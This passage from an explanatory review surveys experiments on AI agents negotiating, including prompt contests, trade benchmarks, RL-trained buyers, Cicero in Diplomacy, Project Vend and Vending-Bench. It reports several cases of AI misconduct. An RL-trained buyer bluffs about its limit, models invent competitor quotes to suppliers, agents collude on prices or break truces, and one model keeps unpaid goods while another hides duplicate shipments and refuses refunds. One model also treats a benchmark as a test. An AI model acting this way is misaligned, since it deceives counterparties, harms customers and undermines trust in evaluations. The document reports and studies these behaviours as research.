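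With samples that large, researchers can rank agents precisely and measure errors too rare to show up in 40 deals with students. If they also know both sides' payoffs, they can calculate the best possible result and see how far the agents fall short of it.

Like ANAC, these contests can't show whether the winner would beat a person, because the ranking depends on who takes part and people would be a different set of opponents. Suppose one bicycle buyer always demands $50 of the $60 at stake and another always asks for half. If 90% of sellers accept any offer and the rest refuse to take less than half, the first buyer averages $45 and the second $30. If only half of the sellers accept any offer, the first buyer averages $25 and the second still averages $30.

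### The MIT competition

In February 2025, researchers at MIT invited people to write prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 286 people wrote prompts and the agents held 182,812 negotiations. The researchers ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini, so any consistent difference between agents came from the prompts.

In the final round, nearly 200 agents each negotiated with every other agent in both roles. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* lists the three exercises: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. Each agent had to use a single prompt for all three. The organizers scored how much value an agent claimed, how much value the pair created, how few messages they needed and what impression the agent left. To measure that impression, they had the opposing agent fill in a questionnaire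 about fairness and satisfaction that researchers had designed for people.

About a third of these talks failed, compared with about 8% of the students' sessions with GPT-5. In the chair sale, the least successful agent gained about $10 on average and the most successful about $49. The same model can evidently negotiate very well or very badly by the standards of this field, depending on its prompt.

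To find out which prompts worked, the organizers had another model rate each one from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. Warmer agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. But Walsh reports that aggressive agents were also more likely to end up without a deal, though they sometimes got strong terms when they reached one.

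MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was prompted to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It was good at reaching deals, creating and claiming value, and leaving a good impression.

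Entrants seem to have expected the opposite, since those who revised their prompts after a practice round made them less warm and more dominant on average.

The organizers did not assign warmth at random, and people who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways, so warmth itself may not be what helped. A warm agent also has an obvious advantage when the other side rates its manner. The higher deal rate is more surprising, because an agent that only maximized its own payoff would not walk away from good terms just because its counterpart was rude. But ruthless agents may also have offered worse terms, which could be why their opponents walked away.

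MIT Sloan quotes Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study, comparing the result with tournaments the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. His programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other, and "nice" strategies did well. But those programs played the same opponent repeatedly and could punish bad behavior. The MIT agents did not remember earlier negotiations, so a good reputation can't explain why warmth helped. Vaccaro's co-author Jared Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even when treated badly.

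The prompt for NegoMate, the overall winner, had the model write out its role and aims, the importance of each issue, and its walk-away terms before negotiating. MIT Sloan points out that people could not realistically prepare this thoroughly for nearly 400 negotiations, although few people ever need to prepare for that many. Newer models often reason before answering without such a prompt, so NegoMate's advantage might be smaller today. Scaffolding similarly did little to help GPT-5 in PieArena.

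Some agents also tricked others into revealing private information.

The researchers checked the impression scores against ratings from people. Members of the team had run a separate study in which people negotiated with other people or with AI and rated the experience on the same questionnaire. A model then read each transcript and predicted the person's ratings. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.58 across 228 cases, so an agent's impression score is a rough guide to how a person would feel. The check compared only ratings, so it doesn't show whether the people or the AI got better deals.

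### Five models haggling over price

The MIT organizers varied the prompt and kept the model fixed. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) instead gave the same instructions to five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Every model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, making 15,000 negotiations in all. The seller named a price first, and the pair had up to ten rounds. In a third of the cases, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal.

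The most successful model got the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then lowered its price over several rounds. The most accommodating model, as a buyer, got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. The low number of deals seems surprising, because a buyer that concedes quickly should close more of them. Perhaps such a buyer reaches its limit early, while the seller, having seen it concede every time, keeps waiting for a better offer.

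These results are more consistent with the MIT competition than they may seem, because a seller can ask for a lot at first and still be pleasant and willing to move, whereas "The Art of the Deal" gave its opponents little reason to keep negotiating. Five models are too few to isolate the effect of opening high, since they differ in many other ways. All five also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

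The models rarely broke their own limits. When no worthwhile deal existed, buyers accepted a losing price at most 0.4% of the time. The rate for sellers ranged from zero for OpenAI's o3 to 2.3% for its GPT-4.1. In PieArena, by contrast, more than a third of the models failed the land sale at least once. One reason may be that Bergemann and colleagues instructed their agents to calculate the value of a price before accepting it. Checking a price against a limit is also easier than noticing that two sides want incompatible uses of the same land.

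### Contracts that lose money

Errors become more common when the calculation is harder. Liang and Xu studied supply-chain negotiations in which a seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 or 40 units, while the seller considers both equally likely. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and get nothing if they fail.

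Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 40 units, which is the best quantity. Because demand will sometimes fall short, the buyer will sell about 36 units on average, for $2,160. The goods cost the seller $1,200, so the pie is about $960, and any payment between $1,200 and $2,160 leaves both sides better off. A buyer that forgets about unsold units would expect $2,400 in sales and might accept a payment of $2,300, losing about $140 on average.

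In 2,160 of the 9,840 negotiations, each of nine models faced a copy of itself. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and the baselines were older models from the same companies. The table compares them with the computed equilibrium. The last column counts contracts in which at least one side could expect to lose money.

| Models | Talks that ended in a deal | Average rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after the cost of delay | Loss-making contracts |
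|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

In the equilibrium, the two sides agree in the first round when the buyer opens. When the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. If each side opens half the time and half the buyers have high demand, agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

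The large losses the table shows for the models' extra rounds depend on an assumed penalty for delay. Liang and Xu reduced a deal's value by between 10% and 60% per round, depending on the side and the experiment. Two models can exchange offers in seconds, so a real firm would lose this much only if each round involved something slow, such as a manager's approval. Liang and Xu call the measure a stress test. Without the penalty, the extra rounds seem worthwhile, because the flagships ended with better contracts than the baseline models did.

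The loss-making contracts are a more serious problem. Every model had instructions to reject them, but GPT-4o-mini entered into one in 36% of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B did so in 20%. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third baseline model and the only one of the three that reasons before it answers. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn, as in the example above.

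The flagship models signed no loss-making contracts when they negotiated with copies of themselves. In 1,440 negotiations between flagships from different companies, they signed only three (about 0.2%), all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. The automatic profit check that Liang and Xu recommend for weaker models would prevent these errors too.

GPT-4o-mini, which had the worst record of the nine models, powered every agent in the MIT competition. The MIT exercises involved easier arithmetic, so its agents may not have made the same mistakes. But the competition measured the effects of warmth and dominance only in a weak model, and a flagship model might respond differently to the same prompts.

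### How the provider changes the split

Better models created more value in this experiment, but they did not always get a larger share of it. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the profit averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, it was 91%.

A result like that could come from a strong buyer or a weak seller, and matches between copies of the same model can't distinguish the two. Liang and Xu therefore matched the three flagships against one another, with each playing both buyer and seller. The table combines those results with the matches between copies, and each figure is the buyer's share.

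| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max got the largest share as a buyer against every seller, and the smallest share as a seller against every buyer. Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model in matches between companies, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer. But that average includes matches against Qwen3-Max, the easiest seller, and Qwen3-Max's own average does not. A firm might therefore prefer Qwen3-Max for buying, but should use another model for selling. Even as a buyer, Qwen3-Max leads Gemini 3 Pro by only about five points against the GPT-5.2 seller.

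When two models from the same company negotiated, the better one gained more. GPT-5.2 got 65% of the profit when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it.

The experiment can't explain the differences between providers, which might come from training data or from how each company teaches its models to behave. The differences also depend on the format. When the agents could exchange only numbers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against its own copy rose from 42% to 51%. A firm that wants to know how its agent will do should test it in the role and format it will use.

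### Patience as a setting

The prompts also gave both agents each side's discount factor, a measure of patience like the one in Rubinstein's model. If the buyer kept 90% of its payoff after each round and the seller only 40%, the buyer got 71% of the profit on average in negotiations between copies of the same model. With those figures reversed, it got 40%. In equilibrium, the buyer would get about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second. The splits shifted in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to even, somewhat as they did among people in the experiments of Ochs and Roth.

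Liang and Xu compared four factors that together explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. They calculate that patience accounts for 90% of that 15%. The provider was not one of the four factors.

Still, a swing of about 30 percentage points is large, and a prompt is easy to change. Liang and Xu distinguish the real cost of delay to a firm from the patience that the firm writes into its agent's prompt. A buyer who needs parts by Friday could tell its agent to bargain as though it had all year. The best setting depends on the model and the role, because an agent that is too patient may waste rounds when delay is actually expensive.

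Both agents in the experiment received both discount factors as established facts, but a real supplier can't see the buyer's prompt and has little reason to believe a buyer who claims to be in no hurry. The setting might still make the buyer's agent hold out longer, but some of the effect probably came from the seller knowing about it. If both firms used the same setting, they could also cancel out each other's advantage and take longer to agree.

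### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that knows the other side's priorities should be able to make trades like Ruth and Omar's to its own advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce tested whether AI agents do this. They had two agents negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms including price, delivery date, warranty and color. Each agent had private weights for how much it valued each term.

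The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in negotiations where neither agent, only the seller, only the buyer, or both had a ranked list of the other's priorities, and ran each version 100 times. When only the seller had a list, it did worse than without one, and the buyer did better. When both had lists, their combined score rose by about 5%, but the buyer got all of the gain, and the seller still did worse than when neither had a list.

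The agents had understood the lists. The researchers could read the reasoning the model wrote before each offer, and in it the model often identified the other side's priorities early and correctly.

To see how the agents used this knowledge, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the one before it. They measured how far the new offer moved toward what the agent believed the other side wanted, and how far toward the agent's own top priorities. A good trade does both. For example, if a buyer badly wants an extended warranty, the seller should offer it and ask for a higher price. The agents often moved toward what the other side wanted without moving toward their own priorities, which is like adding the warranty for free.

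The opening price also had too much influence. Final agreements were much more closely related to the first price in the conversation than to how much the agents valued the terms.

In a second experiment, the agents had to name something to give up and something to ask for before they made an offer. Their individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Planning one trade is apparently not enough, because the agent also has to keep asking for its side when the other agent ignores the request or offers less.

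Some of this may be particular to Alibaba's models, since Qwen3-Max was also a very generous seller in the supply-chain experiment. But Cosentino and colleagues replicated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1, so the problem is probably not limited to Alibaba's models. Both models date from the first half of 2025, and the experiments can't show how newer ones would do.

### Training a model to haggle

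Besides giving a model instructions, developers can change the model itself with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the eBay agent. In a price negotiation, software can score each attempt from the final price, so nobody has to judge whether the model bargained well.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way. They started with a medium-sized Qwen3 model and used an untrained copy of it as the seller. The training repeats the following steps:

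1. The software picks one of 802 products from Amazon and gives the buyer a secret budget and the seller a secret cost.
2. The two models take turns. In each turn, a model writes private reasoning, a message, and a formal move such as an offer or an acceptance. The software removes the reasoning before it passes the rest to the other side, and it blocks any sale below the seller's cost.
3. When the talks end, the software calculates the buyer's score.
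4. The software compares the scores of several attempts. It then adjusts the buyer so that the choices it made in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If the two sides agree on a price P, the score is

(B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. In the bicycle sale, a price of $65 would score 35/60, or 0.58, which is simply the buyer's pie share. Leaving without a deal scores zero. An offer above the budget scores −1 and ends the talks, so when the seller's cost is higher than the budget, the best the buyer can do is leave.

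At first the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, which raised its share, but its offers eventually became so low that many talks failed. It then raised its opening offers slightly and reached more deals. In the second half of training, it lowered them again but negotiated for longer and still reached agreement in about 90% of cases.

Liu and colleagues give an example with a $70 beauty product and a budget of $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and offered its full $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10 and moved to $25 and then $30. It told the seller, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer," and the seller accepted.

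That statement was false because the buyer could have paid another $26. PieArena's judge would have counted it as a lie. The score depends only on the price and the rules of the exercise, so the training rewards a false claim whenever it lowers the price. Facebook's program learned to bluff in much the same way in 2017.

The next table compares the trained buyer with other models on 128 products not used in its training. The first three columns of figures cover negotiations with the kind of seller it was trained against, and the last covers those with GPT-5.4 as the seller.

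| Buyer | Average score | Talks that ended in a deal | Pie share in completed deals | Average score against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.77 | 92% | 84% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 37% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 92% | 33% | 0.12 |
| Same Qwen3 model, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% | −0.27 |

The trained buyer did far better than much larger models, including Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that is more than 30 times its size. The buyer also kept its advantage over GPT-5.4 against a seller it had not encountered in training, so it had not just learned the weaknesses of one opponent.

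But this compares a model trained on this exact task, always as the buyer and over a single price, with models that had only a prompt. The results provide no evidence that the trained model could sell or make trade-offs across several issues.

It also succeeded partly by giving up deals. Against GPT-5.4, it reached agreement in only 75% of talks, while several other buyers did so in more than 90%. As in the theory of one-sided offers, a firm would welcome the higher average score, but the two sides together would gain less.

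The balance between price and deals depends on how developers train the models. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models, first by having them imitate example negotiations and then by reinforcement learning. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the pie but reduced the number of deals they reached. Reinforcement learning reversed the drop in deals but also some of the gain in share. They blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a deal at a loss.

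All the opponents in both training studies were language models. People may be much less patient than models with a buyer who offers $10 for a $70 product, as they were with Facebook's program. GPT-5.4 may be an especially easy opponent, because in the Osaka experiment it made more generous counteroffers than people did.

Liu and colleagues varied the seller's personality. The trained buyer averaged 0.70 against a seller that begged for a higher price, 0.50 against one that insulted it, and 0.12 against one told to refuse almost everything. It still did better against that last seller than GPT-5.4, which scored about zero, but most of its gains had disappeared. Its gains against people would depend largely on how many of them bargain like that seller.

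## Evidence from open-ended negotiations

GPT-5 and the business students did about equally well when negotiating over seven issues in PieArena, but the researchers had listed the issues and scored every outcome for both sides. More open-ended tests usually relax only one or two of the six features that distinguish a scored exercise from negotiating a peace treaty.

### Diplomacy: fixed rules, open conversation

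In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They talk privately before each round of moves, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players don't have to keep their promises. The parties, the moves and the winning condition are fixed, as in a constrained negotiation, but players decide whom to talk to, what to offer and whom to believe.

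Meta's researchers described Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in Science in 2022. It chose its moves and its words together:

1. A planning module used the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player would do.
2. It then looked for moves that would do well against those predictions, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play.
3. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games received the planned moves, both for Cicero and for the player it was writing to, and wrote a message that fit them.
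4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.

The penalty addressed the problem that had defeated Facebook's program in 2017: tactics that worked only on simulated partners.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It scored more than double their average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its opponents generally did not know one player was a machine, so it avoided the worse offers people make to opponents they know are AI.

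The ranking doesn't show how much of this success came from negotiating. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games with people and found that Cicero consistently outplayed them but had limited ability to persuade and deceive. Its advantage therefore seems to have come more from choosing good moves than from persuading other players.

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *AI Deception*. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack.

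Cicero's design explains some of its broken promises. Its messages matched its plan when it wrote them, but it kept revising the plan, and nothing in the design held it to earlier promises. This doesn't explain the North Sea example, where the plan to attack came before the promise.

Later work has made language models better at the game but has not repeated the comparison with people. *DipLLM* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapted a language model to the version without conversation and outperformed Cicero using 1.5% as much training data. General models can now play the full game from instructions alone. When Alex Duffy of the media company Every had 18 of them compete in 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived the others. Claude Opus 4 was deceived by the promise of a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow.

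### Several parties and many rounds

A Diplomacy player gains territory only at someone else's expense, while most commercial deals can benefit both sides. Feng, Chen and He (2026), in *SidConArena*, turned another board game, Sidereal Confluence, into a test of language models in an economy where everyone needs to trade. No player produces enough of the right resources to run all its own factories. Each turn has three stages:

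1. Players message one another and propose trades of any bundle of resources. An accepted trade is binding and takes effect at once.
2. Each player runs its factories, which might turn three units of energy into one of a more advanced resource.
3. Players submit sealed bids for colonies and technologies, using a resource called Ships as money. The highest bidder chooses first, and successful bidders pay their full bids.

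A player's final score is the value of what they hold at the end. The payoffs and the last turn are fixed, but players must find their own trading partners and decide what to include in each deal. They must also judge how much a resource is worth to them now, because a colony bought early can produce for the rest of the game.

When copies of one model filled every seat, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.7, a Chinese model released after GPT-5, did much worse. Feng and colleagues also ran a tournament of 20 games with different models at the same table. The strongest models stayed competitive, although the order changed somewhat. Twenty games are too few to rank models with similar results in a game where players start with different resources.

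The models rarely had trouble with the rules but often misjudged prices. The instructions valued a Ship at about one unit. GPT-4o-mini paid three units' worth of other resources for a Ship, and Claude Opus 4 offered two units' worth. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus asked for resources worth 5.5 units in exchange for a Ship and described this as fair. Feng and colleagues suggest that the word "ship" and its use in auctions led the models to value a Ship above its stated value.

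Some of these prices may have been reasonable, since a player who is one Ship short of winning a valuable colony should pay well above the list price. Feng and colleagues also count as an error a trade in which DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up one Ship for resources worth two units, even though this was a good deal for DeepSeek at list prices. They chose the examples by hand and don't estimate how common such errors were.

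The models also accepted offers too readily. In one game, an agent held a scarce resource that several others wanted, and it accepted the first offer because the terms looked reasonable. It could have waited or told the first bidder about the others, much as Sebenius's packaging company used a new buyer to pressure the rest.

### What a buyer wants and what a seller hides

Many buyers would rather pay a little more for the camera they want than save money on a different one. A score based only on price misses this. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tried to measure it with AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets in which one language model buys from another. They scored the buyer as follows:

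score = 1.01 × (W − P)/(W − C) + 0.88 × (A − P)/(A − C) + 1.10 × S

W is the most the buyer would pay, P the final price, C the seller's cost and A the seller's opening price. S measures how closely the description of the purchased item matches the description of what the buyer wanted. If the bicycle seller opened at $110 and settled at $65, a buyer who wanted exactly that bicycle would score about 2.26 out of 3.

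The weights came from 180 online workers who read pairs of negotiations and chose the better one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the combined score got 0.80 at predicting their choices, compared with 0.68 for profit alone. So doing well depends on more than price. But the workers were judging someone else's purchase, and each simulated buyer started with a fixed budget and a stated preference, so the test doesn't cover buyers who work out what they want during the talks.

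The table averages the individual results of five buyers, all GPT or Gemini models from 2024 or earlier. Every market except the plain one allowed deception, such as false claims about quality.

| Market | One product: deals | One product: score | Several products: deals | Several products: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.4% | 1.20 | – | – |
| Deception allowed | 78.6% | 1.27 | 89.2% | 1.37 |
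| Monopoly seller | 75.2% | 1.17 | 80.4% | 1.24 |
| Payment in installments | 83.0% | 1.21 | 84.3% | 1.19 |
| Seller with a bad reputation | 68.1% | 1.10 | 85.3% | 1.37 |

When deception was allowed, giving the buyer several products to choose from instead of one raised the deal rate by 10.62 percentage points. Oh and colleagues attribute that increase to allowing deception, but with one product, allowing deception hardly changed the deal rate and raised the buyer's score by only about 0.07.

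A monopoly reduced both deals and scores, as economic theory would suggest. A bad reputation hurt the seller much more when it had only one product to offer. The models responded to changes in bargaining power in the expected direction, but some of their offers were strange. For example, GPT-4o-mini offered $480 for a camera, then $475, then $450, then $480 again.

Newer models did better when Oh and colleagues put the scoring formula in the buyer's instructions. Across six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score for one product rose from 1.58 to 1.75, while the share of negotiations ending in a deal stayed at about 96%. The formula encouraged buyers to guess the seller's cost and calculate what each price would be worth. This may help agents use what they know about the other side, which Cosentino and colleagues' agents often failed to do. But a real buyer seldom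 has a formula for what the client wants. In Project Deal, a marketplace where AI agents traded for Anthropic employees, one agent bought its owner a snowboard just like one he already had.

### Customers who push for discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a language model in charge of a real shop, where customers could ask for anything and keep asking. The shop was a small refrigerator and some baskets of goods in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

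In the first phase, in early 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Customers talked it into numerous discount codes, then used them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes at a loss because it had quoted prices without checking its costs. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the 25% employee discount, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days.

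Claudius also missed good deals when nobody was pressuring it. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. A pricing exercise would have listed the drink's cost and value, but in the shop Claudius had to recognize that the message was an offer worth pursuing.

For the second phase, the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. After the company added a second agent as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Weeks with losses largely disappeared.

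The chief executive probably deserves little credit. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective changes. Customers had also begun to tire of pushing for deals. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear from the results how much the newer models helped.

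Some customers found other weaknesses. One proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January delivery. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another customer, offering no evidence, persuaded Claudius that his whole department had voted in an election to name the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual chief executive. In a scored exercise, an agent never has to check whether a proposed term is legal or whether the person making a claim has the authority to make it.

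Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the shop. The reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They were trying to break the system, and most customers would not try so hard. But anyone can talk to a public sales agent, and one person who finds a trick can tell thousands of others.

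The company suspects that much of the trouble came from training its models to be helpful. That seems plausible for the discounts, because the agent talks to the customer while the owner is absent. But it can't be the whole explanation, since a shopkeeper eager to help should have readily ordered the soft drink.

### A year of bargaining with suppliers

Claudius mostly bargained with its customers. Bargaining with suppliers matters more in *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated test from Andon Labs, which helped run the shop. A model gets $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after making an attractive offer, and even a reliable supplier can go out of business. Customers may also demand refunds.

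A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so one bad agreement can affect months of business. According to Andon Labs, the most successful models work steadily throughout the year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. The final balance also depends on stocking and pricing, so it doesn't measure bargaining alone.

The next table shows average final balances from 2026 and whether the testers caught the model lying to suppliers. They counted a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had invented the number.

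| Model | Average balance | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives examples of the lies. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had already refused. The new supplier matched the invented price, about 26% below what the model had been paying. In another run, the model multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and claimed an earlier distributor had charged the resulting prices for months.

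The lie about soda clearly paid off, but GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the table without lying. The comparison can't show whether it would have earned even more by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that was more honest than its predecessors and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8's successor in the test, Claude Fable 5, went back to inventing lower quotes from competitors. These models differ in too many ways to establish how honesty affects earnings. Real suppliers might also ask for an invoice to verify a competitor's quote.

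Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, came only twelfth. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also identified the scenario as a test and recalled details from a paper about that test. It treated supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps. This may have made it more cautious than it would be with a real business, so its rank may understate its ability.

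Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 on this test, about four times GPT-6 Astra's score, but no one earned that amount in an actual run. *Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the same figure a theoretical optimum, which few people would reach. It also gives a human score of $844 over 67 days on the original test, which had different rules. Depending on which figure we use, the models are either far behind a very good human player or possibly well ahead of an ordinary one.

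### Promises to rivals, suppliers and customers

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can make agreements with one another. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, describes a game in which every model bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

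Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Moonshot's Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Many of these truces were attempts to keep prices high, so customers benefited when the truces failed. A model that never joins such an agreement is more trustworthy than one that joins and keeps it. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and never took part.

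Whether a model keeps its promises to suppliers and customers is a better test. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and Andon Labs found that it refused most refund requests. Such behavior raises the final balance, which is all the benchmark scores, but a real business would still have to deal with the damage to its reputation after the year ended.

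SidConArena can't test any of this, because its trades become binding as soon as both sides agree. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out conditional agreements, reputation and betrayal.

### Whether skill carries over

On one reading of this evidence, AI does well against people only when someone has fixed the task and attached a score to it. GPT-5 could calculate the value of a job package almost perfectly, but Claudius missed an $85 profit on a six-pack. Tests of other business tasks support this reading. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees on its own work tasks. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general capability index.

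Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* goes further by letting models choose and run real businesses. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, each with $1,000, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because the others spent and lost more. These results are weak evidence that models bargain badly, because many businesses run by people would also lose money in their first 77 hours, and the rules left little room for negotiation by banning unprompted contact with potential customers.

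The other reading is that the boundary is moving as models improve. The best balance on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation that combines haggling with months of planning, rose from $5,478 in November 2025 to $15,515 in September 2026. But the simulation has one clear score and its suppliers are also language models, so the gains could come from getting better at the kind of task that machines are good at under the first reading.

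Comparisons with people could help settle this, but hardly any exist outside Diplomacy. SidConArena has a web interface for human players, but Feng and colleagues ran no systematic games with them. In AgoraBench, people only judged finished conversations. Project Vend had human customers but no human shopkeeper facing the same requests, and a human employee might also have given away some snacks when colleagues joked around. A direct test would have people and models negotiate the same deal twice, once from a score sheet and once from a description of a client's situation, with experts or the client judging the results. If the models' advantage shrank in the second version, the fixed task would explain part of that advantage.

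The improvements in Project Vend suggest that both readings are partly right. The most useful changes included showing the agent its costs and making it check prices before quoting them, which made its decisions more like those in a constrained negotiation. Developers can add such checks so that software can handle more kinds of deals, even without a better model. But they first have to know what to check, and nobody at Anthropic had anticipated the need for a rule about onions.

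## Experiments in which agents bargain on someone's behalf

Most of the agents in the experiments so far received their goals as a score sheet, a budget or a limit. An agent that bargains for a real person first has to find out what that person wants, and the person then bears the consequences of whatever it agrees to.

A more skilled agent also gives its principal more bargaining power. If one agent sells the bicycle for $65 and another would have sold it for only $55, the seller makes $10 more by using the first agent, with no change in their own negotiating skill.

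*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent gains from talking to its principal. Some agents received the principal's preferences in writing. Others had to learn them from a user, whom they could consult before and during the talks and who had to approve the deal. Across seven bargaining games, agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. When the user took part only in the opening consultation, the gain was 7.0%, about half as much.

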